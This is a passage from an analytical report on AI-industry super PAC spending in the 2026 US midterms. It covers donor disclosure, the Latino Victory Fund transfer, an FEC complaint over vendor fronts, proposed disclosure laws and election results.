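Public First Action supplied about 85 percent of its super PACs' new money through September, nearly three times the highest share in the table. Its share was at least as high at the end of March, the table's cut-off date, because most of the super PACs' named donors gave in May and June.

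The comparison reverses in dollars, so anyone worried about anonymous money in American elections would reasonably start with the parties. Senate Majority PAC received $25 million from its nonprofit in March alone, slightly more than Public First Action had given its own super PACs by the end of September.

Other groups have also depended more heavily on money from undisclosed donors than the party leaders do. Petry's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2026) found that groups with undisclosed donors had provided 36 percent of the $49.4 million behind the super PACs supporting three Texas Senate candidates. Petry wrote the review for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours tighter rules. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that a nonprofit only weeks old had given at least $26 million to a group of Democratic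 super PACs late in the midterms. A watchdog has filed a federal complaint against that nonprofit.

The structure is standard, but the network relies on it unusually heavily. A new network might be expected to have fewer named donors than a party committee with decades of fundraising, though Leading the Future was also new and named nearly all of its donors.

### The Latino Victory Fund transfer

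In June, Public First Action paid for election work through a super PAC outside its network, and this time voters couldn't see even the nonprofit's name before they voted.

The race was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Colorado on 30 June. Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the state's AI Act, was running against Shannon Bird. Latino Victory Fund, which works to elect Latinos, had endorsed Rutinel the previous October. The group did not have much money. Its report for April shows that it had raised $363,456 since the start of the year and had $912,725 in the bank.

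Latino Victory Fund spent about $2 million on the race in June. A notice it filed on 10 June lists $490,000 for television and digital advertising supporting Rutinel and puts the fund's total for the contest at $1 million. According to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*, the fund eventually spent $1 million supporting him and $1 million opposing Bird, on advertisements that began on 9 and 16 June.

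Public First Action had given Latino Victory Fund $2 million. Neither group announced this before the vote, and the reporting schedule didn't require them to. Latino Victory Fund had to report its advertising within a day or two, but it lists its donors in monthly reports, which come out around the 20th of the following month. If the money had arrived in May, the donation would have been disclosed ten days before the primary. Transformer reported that the disclosure was due in July, so the money presumably arrived in June.

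Rutinel won, and Transformer published the story the next day. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, Public First Action's spokesperson, confirmed the $2 million and said he expected Latino Victory Fund to include it in its next report. He added that Public First Action "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen which advertisements to run. Latino Victory Fund and Rutinel's campaign did not respond to Transformer.

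The early endorsement gives this explanation some support, because Latino Victory Fund had its own reasons to help Rutinel. But the fund could not have spent $2 million from the money it had in April, and the amount it spent matches the gift. Public First Action must at least have had a good idea of where the money would go. The explanation also doesn't account for the timing, which was Transformer's main complaint.

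Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center who did not know which groups were involved when she commented, said it was relatively uncommon for a PAC to route money through another PAC with its own electoral history. She compared this to "pop-up" PACs, which operatives create shortly before an election so that the first donor report falls after the vote. She said it looked like one of several ways groups were trying to hide the source of their money.

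Ports also gave an innocent reason for such a gift. A group like Latino Victory Fund may be better at getting its voters to the polls, and Transformer noted that about 40 percent of the district is Latino. The *New York Times* had reported that House Majority PAC was discouraging the main AI groups from spending in this race, so a less innocent reason may be that Public First Action wanted to avoid annoying Democratic leaders as much as alarming voters. This is a guess about motive that the group hasn't confirmed.

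None of this was illegal, according to Transformer. In Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Saurav Ghosh wrote about a different PAC that had used reporting deadlines to hide its funding until after primaries. He said the strategy "is not currently prohibited" but undermines the spirit of the disclosure rules.

The Colorado transfer is harder to defend as standard practice than the gifts to the group's own super PACs. When Jobs and Democracy PAC buys an advertisement, its name appears in the spending report within days, and reporters know which network it belongs to. Public First Action could have used that PAC in Colorado. The advertisements Transformer examined on Google and Meta did not reveal Public First Action's involvement either, since they were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Even the July report would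 identify only Public First Action, not the people who had given it the $2 million.

The group hasn't always done this. Earlier in the year it supported Scott Wiener, a House candidate in California, through a PAC that the investor Garry Tan and other technology figures also funded. Transformer found that the group's support became public well before election day.

### How open is Leading the Future?

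The rival network discloses much more about who funds its election advertising. By late April, according to Campaign Legal Center's (2026) complaint against its affiliates, the Leading the Future super PAC had reported $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm and $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman. Its affiliates had also reported $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and $250,000 from a company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software contractor Palantir. Someone who sees a Think Big advertisement can look up these names in a few minutes, but can't find out who gave most of the money behind Jobs and Democracy.

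Transformer gave Leading the Future credit for this but pointed out several limits. One is the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which gets money from Leading the Future and, Transformer thought, almost certainly from undisclosed donors too. Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites a *Wired* report that Build American AI was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Petry notes that the FEC's rules for other campaign spending don't cover payments to influencers, so the public may never learn how much the nonprofit spends this way. Transformer considered the nonprofit secondary because it wasn't the network's main tool for influencing elections. That seems fair, and by the same reasoning, the part of Public First Action's budget that really does go to education is secondary too.

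Leading the Future also received $100,000 from Perplexity, less than a thousandth of what it had raised. Transformer described Perplexity as a government contractor that the law bars from election spending, and said it had given through a "technically separate entity" called Perplex AI. The ban covers indirect gifts, but whether it covered this one would depend on which entity held the contract and whose money it was, and Transformer's article doesn't establish either. Still, money from a company linked to a contractor went to a super PAC, which many people wrongly thought had happened with Anthropic's gift.

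A donor's name doesn't always reveal whose interests the donor represents, either. The Brockmans say they give in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has published a statement that no outside political group speaks for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objected that the statement didn't mention that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the Leading the Future network. Anthropic's chief executive and several employees also gave to the other side's super PACs as individuals, but Anthropic itself has openly funded the nonprofit at the centre of that side's network.

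### The complaint against American Mission and Think Big

Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC on 5 May 2026 against Leading the Future's two main affiliates, concerning the companies that receive their money rather than their donors.

Super PACs have to name anyone they pay more than $200 in a year. Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million, with 96.8 percent going to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had reported $4.4 million, with 94.4 percent going to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mailbox services in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center could find no website for either company and no clients outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for services as different as polling, television advertising, text messages and bank fees.

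Campaign Legal Center infers in its complaint that Lantern and Summit Ridge were fronts and that other firms did the work. Even if that is true, the super PACs may not have had to name those firms, because a campaign doesn't normally have to list its contractors' subcontractors. The FEC established this in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, but relied on three facts about the contractor: it was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that none of these is true of Lantern or Summit Ridge.

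It has some precedents. In 1996, for example, a Senate candidate hid his payments to a phone-bank company linked to the white supremacist David Duke by sending the money through his media firm. The FEC treated the media firm as a conduit and settled with the campaign.

Other precedents are less helpful to the complaint. In a 2022 case about a committee called MAGA PAC, three commissioners voted to dismiss similar allegations because they thought a committee had to name a subcontractor only when the company it paid was just a conduit for the intended recipient. Campaign Legal Center was asking the FEC to expand the rule at the time, which they took as a sign that the existing rule was uncertain. The complaint rejects their view as legally flawed, and the dismissal led to a lawsuit.

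The evidence against the two super PACs is circumstantial. Campaign Legal Center more or less acknowledges this when it says that public records don't show who runs the two companies. But the evidence is good, because it would be quite a coincidence for two unrelated firms to appear in the same state on the same day, each able to do nearly everything a campaign needs and each working only for this network.

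The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law, according to the abstract of Birnbaum's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). They continued the payments, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's October investigation, puts the totals at $21.3 million to Lantern and $17.4 million to Summit Ridge. It adds that Leading the Future had told *Wired* in a statement that its tactics were legal. Ports suggested to The Intercept that the real vendors might not want to appear in FEC reports. Campaign Legal Center has said this may be because working against AI regulation is controversial, or because political consultants usually face pressure to work for only one party.

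The complaint remained unresolved in early December because the FEC still had no quorum, though the FEC can take it up once it has enough members, according to the Congressional Research Service. The three commissioners who took the narrow view in 2022 have all left. The two remaining commissioners are Democrats, Greenwood reports, and the nominees who would restore the quorum are Republicans. The FEC would then have only four members, so either nominee could block an investigation.

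If the allegation is true, Leading the Future's super PACs disclose who gave the money but hide who received it, while Public First's super PACs name vendors such as Bryson Gillette but mostly can't or won't disclose who gave. A hidden payee can matter, as the David Duke case shows, but for most voters it is more useful to know who funded an advertisement than which firm produced it, so Public First's network does worse on this point. The complaint carries more legal weight because it alleges a violation, which Transformer's criticism of Public First Action doesn't.

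### Which rules would have revealed the donors

Under current law, the public can most easily learn a donor's name when the donor gives directly to a super PAC, as Cohen did. The Disclose Act, a bill that Petry supports, would require every group that spends money on federal campaigns to name its major donors. If the bill counted transfers to super PACs as spending, Public First Action would have had to name the people behind the $5.5 million. It might also have had to name Anthropic, depending on whether the rule covered all major donors or only those whose money could go into elections.

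That alone might not have helped voters in Colorado, who needed the information before 30 June. Super PACs already have to report large expenditures within a day or two. A similar deadline for large contributions would have revealed Public First Action's role while the advertisements were still running. Voters would have needed both rules to also learn who funded the nonprofit.

Petry also supports the Honest Ads Act. He writes that the two bills together would extend campaign finance rules to online political advertising and social media, which might cover some of Build American AI's work with influencers. Campaign Legal Center also wants stricter reporting and has asked the FEC to make committees name more of their subcontractors. In its September study, the group argued that disclosure wouldn't be enough and that the country should overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election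 spending.

Reformers have a good constitutional argument for disclosure. Petry points out that in *Citizens United* the Supreme Court also ruled 8–1 that the government may require political spenders to disclose their donors. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter on that question, argued that publishing donors' names exposes them to harassment and retaliation.

His concern has some basis. An AI researcher might hesitate to fund a campaign that an employer opposes, and the Trump administration was in open conflict with Anthropic for most of the year. But employees of Google DeepMind and Meta gave to Public First's super PACs under their own names, as did several people at Anthropic, so the fear evidently didn't stop everyone. Nobody can say how many others it deterred, or how many gave to the nonprofit because of it.

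Opponents also object to how watchdogs use existing rules. AFF, a political committee that Campaign Legal Center accused of reporting violations in an earlier case, called the allegations "hyper-technical" and said they rested on a "novel and unjustified application of the law". This objection has some merit where a rule is vague, as the subcontractor rule is, but it is much weaker against a new law with clear reporting requirements.

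According to Petry, the House has passed the Disclose Act and the Honest Ads Act several times. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, but either bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Public First Action could name its willing donors without waiting for Congress, and Leading the Future's affiliates could publish a list of the firms that made their advertisements.

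## Whether candidates who favour safeguards were outspent

Transformer warned in April that candidates who favour safeguards might be "even more outgunned than expected", because Anthropic's money could not pay for election work. Spending records, nearly complete by December, show that the Leading the Future network outspent the Public First network, though by a smaller ratio than in April. In the one race where the two networks opposed each other, Public First spent far more, but its candidate lost. It is much harder to tell how either side's spending affected the results.

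### Money raised, held and spent

Transformer's warning relied partly on how much money each side had. That was reasonable in April, but a network may not spend all it raises, and Leading the Future finished the year with a lot of money unspent.

| Millions of dollars | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | More than 140 by mid-April | More than 80 by 30 June, plus 20 from Anthropic in July |
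| Raised by its super PACs, according to FEC filings | At least 76 | About 30 by 30 September |
| Still held by its super PACs | Just over 20 after the election | 1.3 in the two spending arms on 30 September |
| Independent expenditures | 37.6 | 26.4 |

Nobody outside the networks can check the two totals in the first row, which are for different dates. The second row is more reliable. Transformer's page on Leading the Future's lead committee lists receipts of $75.5 million by 31 March, and two affiliates raised another $750,000 from other donors.

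Leading the Future was slow to spend this money. Its lead committee held $51 million at the end of March. At the end of June, after passing $20 million to its affiliates, it held $31.5 million by Axios' count. About half of what the network had disclosed eventually went into independent expenditures. The rest was partly meant to frighten politicians and may have done so, but it didn't pay for any advertisements against them.

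Public First's super PACs kept almost nothing in reserve. Their parent may have had plenty, but it doesn't publish its balance.

### Independent expenditures over the year

Independent expenditures are the best measure for comparing the networks, because both have to report them quickly and on the same forms.

| Date | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | $8.15 million | $3.48 million | 2.3 to 1 |
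| End of June | $24 million | $20 million | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 December | $37.6 million | $26.4 million | 1.4 to 1 |

The April figure for Leading the Future is Transformer's total at the time for all "pro-innovation" groups. The payments listed in Transformer's *All Activity* and the few that followed in April add up to that total, and all of them came from Think Big and American Mission. The June figures are from CNBC.

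Public First's December total combines $18.49 million from Jobs and Democracy and $7.88 million from Defending Our Values. On the other side, Citation Needed's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, lists $18.7 million for Think Big, $16.3 million for American Mission and $2.5 million for Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October to help candidates who support data centres. Combining two trackers is a little risky, but Tech Influence Watch's figure for Think Big is within $100,000 of the one in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

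Leading the Future spent about $11 million more than Public First, but counting other groups that supported candidates who favour safeguards can reverse the order. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) used Transformer's late-June totals of nearly $28 million for "pro-safety" groups and $22 million for "pro-innovation" ones. The wider count is better for judging whether the candidates were outspent, because a candidate has little reason to care which friendly committee buys an advertisement. The narrower count is still the better one for judging how Anthropic's restriction affected Public First.

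One race also skews the overall totals, because Public First spent more than half its money on Alex Bores in New York. Without that race, Leading the Future spent $29.4 million and Public First $11.3 million, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. The equivalent ratio in April was about 2.1 to 1, so the gap in the other races grew after Transformer's warning.

Despite that gap, Leading the Future spent money opposing only one candidate, Bores, against whom it spent $8.2 million. Its other $29.4 million went to supporting candidates, so that money could hurt an advocate of safeguards only by helping an opponent. The networks sometimes backed the same candidate. In Oklahoma's Senate race, American Mission had spent $220,617 supporting the Republican Kevin Hern by 9 June, and Defending Our Values eventually spent $808,341 supporting him.

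### The New York primary

As a state legislator, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. He was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Think Big reported its first payment against him on 10 December 2025. In an early advertisement, it argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU (2026).

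Leading the Future told CNBC that it supported the RAISE Act as passed, after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. The network opposed Bores largely because he had wanted the stricter version.

For months his side had much less money:

| Date | Think Big against Bores | Jobs and Democracy for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | $2.4 million | $0.7 million |
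| Early June | $4.2 million | $3.0 million |
| Final | $8.2 million | $15.0 million |

The June figures are from Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. Jobs and Democracy spent about four-fifths of its money in roughly the three weeks before the 23 June vote. When Transformer published its warning, Think Big was outspending Jobs and Democracy by more than three to one, so the warning described Bores' position well at the time, but it was no longer true by election day.

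Published totals for this race differ by about $1.9 million. In The Intercept, Sledge put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, while the final figures above add up to $23.2 million. The difference is in Public First's spending. In late October, Citation Needed still listed only $13.2 million from Jobs and Democracy for Bores, and adding Think Big's spending gives almost exactly Sledge's total.

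A messy filing may explain about half of the remaining $1.8 million. Jobs and Democracy's independent expenditures probably still include the refunded Bryson Gillette payment of about $979,000. If that payment was for Bores, Transformer's figure is about $1 million too high. The safest estimate is that Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million on him, well above Think Big's $8 million.

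Some higher totals include other groups. City & State (2026) cited Politico's tally of around $18 million for Bores, which covered both the Public First network and a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Rogelberg's figure was $19 million. Larsen's committee, You Can Push Back, had reported $1.9 million by early June, and a smaller group called Dream NYC had reported about $580,000. Fortune (2026) reported Lasher's claim in a debate that a crypto billionaire was spending $3.5 million. If he was right, adding these sums to Transformer's figure for Jobs and Democracy gives about $19 million.

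Rogelberg attributed the combined $27 million to "two AI companies", but the filings do not list Anthropic or OpenAI as paying for the advertisements. Lasher made a similar mistake in the debate when he said Anthropic was spending a million dollars to elect Bores.

Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher, Bores's main rival and a fellow state legislator. Together with Think Big's attacks, that makes about $18 million spent against Bores or for Lasher, roughly as much as Bores's supporters spent. Bloomberg wasn't part of an AI network, and nothing suggests that he spent the money because of AI policy. But comparing only the AI groups' spending makes Bores's advantage look much larger than it was.

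Lasher won by 39 percent to Bores' 35 percent, with most of the vote counted. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher had advantages besides money, including endorsements from Nadler and Hochul, and Rogelberg noted that Lasher had been expected to win.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so his win wasn't a defeat for AI regulation. In his victory speech, he told both sides of the AI fight that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

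Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. This is plausible, since the attacks made a little-known legislator nationally famous. But Bores' support would probably have risen in any competent campaign, and he also had at least $13 million of friendly advertising, so his rise in the polls doesn't show how much the attacks helped.

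Money from an AI group could also hurt the candidate it was meant to help. Lasher used the spending for Bores against him, and Schlossberg called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies. This criticism may have offset some of the support the advertisements gained him. A lack of money in June seems unlikely to have caused Bores's defeat, though being outspent in the winter and spring might have done lasting damage.

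### The retreat before November

Both networks spent far less on the general election than on the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

The figure can be roughly reconstructed from his article and Bot Mutiny's summary of it. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on general election races and Public First $1.1 million, for a total of $59.2 million. Leading the Future spent about 31 percent of its $7.4 million, or $2.3 million, in races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated as competitive. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, all of that went to supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Adding the $600,000 that Jobs and Democracy spent against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, gives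 $2.9 million, or 5 percent of the total.

Sledge found that most of the primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt. In a safe seat the primary usually decides who wins, as it did in Manhattan. The 5 percent figure therefore reflects only the networks' reluctance to take part in the fight for control of Congress, and doesn't mean that the other 95 percent went to races that were already decided.

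Leading the Future spent more on Graham after Sledge's cut-off. Tech Influence Watch's final figure is $5.2 million, including some spending from her primary runoff. If Graham and Evans remain the only contested races in the calculation, the share rises to about 9 percent at most, which doesn't change the overall result much.

Rick Claypool, a researcher at Public Citizen, told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. Bot Mutiny describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI regulation, commissioned the poll. Voters often don't know who paid for an advertisement, but the poll still gives AI groups a reason to stay out of close races,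 where their support could become a campaign issue.

This applies to Public First too. Brad Carson told CNBC in July that his group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. Its two spending arms supported or opposed only 16 candidates and spent nothing on the general election until late October. The nonprofit had probably raised more unrestricted money than it had sent to super PACs, so a lack of such money is not an obvious explanation.

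The spending imbalance was largest in the autumn. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election (*Wired*, cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First spent little more than $1 million. But most of Leading the Future's money went to safe seats, where it was unlikely to change who won.

### The November results

Tech Influence Watch, which has the broadest accounting of the results of technology spending, counts $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. That is about $15 million more than the two networks spent. The difference came from groups with differing aims, such as Guardrails Alliance and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

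Molly White, who runs the tracker, sorts general election races by how close forecasters expect them to be. In *Election results*, she calls a race competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning to one party. In a race rated "likely" or "solid" for one party, the tracker records whether the money supported the favourite or the underdog. Races with substantial money on both sides get a separate label.

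*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, by the morning after the election, the side that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals are weak evidence about the AI networks, because cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million on the US Senate race in Ohio alone.

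The individual races are more useful:

| Race | What the network did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout lost to Don Davis in November |
| New York, 15th District | Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | Torres won |
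| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 on Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Graham's defeat was the most embarrassing for Leading the Future. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) reports that a committee created to help supporters of data centres had spent $2.51 million, all of it on her. White's total for AI spending on Graham was nearly $4.1 million on 4 November, and Stan's was $4.8 million a day later. The figure probably rose to $5.2 million because last-minute spending takes time to reach the trackers.

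Public First had spent nearly $8 million through Defending Our Values, mostly on Republican primaries, but most Republicans supported by either network lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. In Texas' 35th District, Public First had spent $1.49 million on Carlos De La Cruz. The Democrat there, Johnny Garcia, ran 21.3 points ahead of the 2024 result, according to *RE* (2026), a memo by The Bench, a group that supported Garcia.

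Colorado was a clearer success. Public First Action had given $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which advertised for Rutinel in the primary, and Jobs and Democracy then spent against his Republican opponent. Rutinel also had $977,000 in primary support from Larsen's You Can Push Back, by White's count, but that committee isn't part of the Public First network.

### How the networks saw it

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, had told The Intercept in October that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were walking away. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election, so it could keep operating, but it had chosen to spend less than it could have.

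Public First's claim is partly right. Leading the Future lost the general election race it spent the most on, and the winner in New York favoured regulation anyway. But Public First also lost the race it spent the most on. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

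After the New York primary, Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto didn't claim credit for beating Bores. He told Axios that the network would go on backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible for Bores's loss. The network may also have wanted to avoid drawing more attention to an unpopular kind of spending. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

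Most of the candidates each network supported won their primaries. By CNBC's count in early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two hadn't yet faced voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them had won except Bores.

### Why the results don't measure the effect of the money

Public First's candidates won ten of eleven races, but between two-thirds and three-quarters of what it had spent by then had gone to the one who lost. The win rate gives a cheap advertisement for a senator who was always going to win the same weight as a $15 million campaign for a challenger.

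Political groups also choose whom to support partly based on who is likely to win, because incumbents make useful allies and backing them improves a group's record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can affect a success rate, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

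The expensive defeats don't show that the money did nothing, either. Groups spend heavily when they expect a close race, so large sums and disappointing results will often go together even if every advertisement helps. Graham might have lost by more without Leading the Future, and she might also have done better if her opponent hadn't been able to connect her with data centres.

National politics shifted a great deal at the same time. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, noted that the country voted slightly over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Republicans whom a group picked in the spring because they looked safe could easily be in trouble by November. Democrats who had no AI money spent against them also ran far ahead of 2024.

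There are several explanations for the Democratic wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed it partly to anger about data centres, and Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war with Iran, an explanation that Tazelaar (2026) repeated with approval in *The Year of the Veteran*. Tazelaar works for a group that had campaigned against the war all year, so he had a reason to favour that explanation. If the war or prices decided most races, the AI networks' results in November mainly reflect which party they happened to back in each race.

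The April warning also depends on comparing these elections with how they would have gone with Anthropic's money in them, which nobody could observe. On paper, adding the full $40 million to Public First's super PACs would have raised their spending from $26 million to $66 million, far above Leading the Future's $37.6 million. But the contractor ban forbade that, and Leading the Future had more than $20 million left to respond with. Other donors might also have given less.

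Only Anthropic's first $20 million could have affected Bores's race, because the company announced its second gift four weeks after he lost. More money in February or March, when Think Big was spending several times as much as Jobs and Democracy, might have helped him more than the rush of advertising in June. But it might also have given Lasher and Schlossberg an earlier and better-founded complaint that AI companies were trying to buy the seat.
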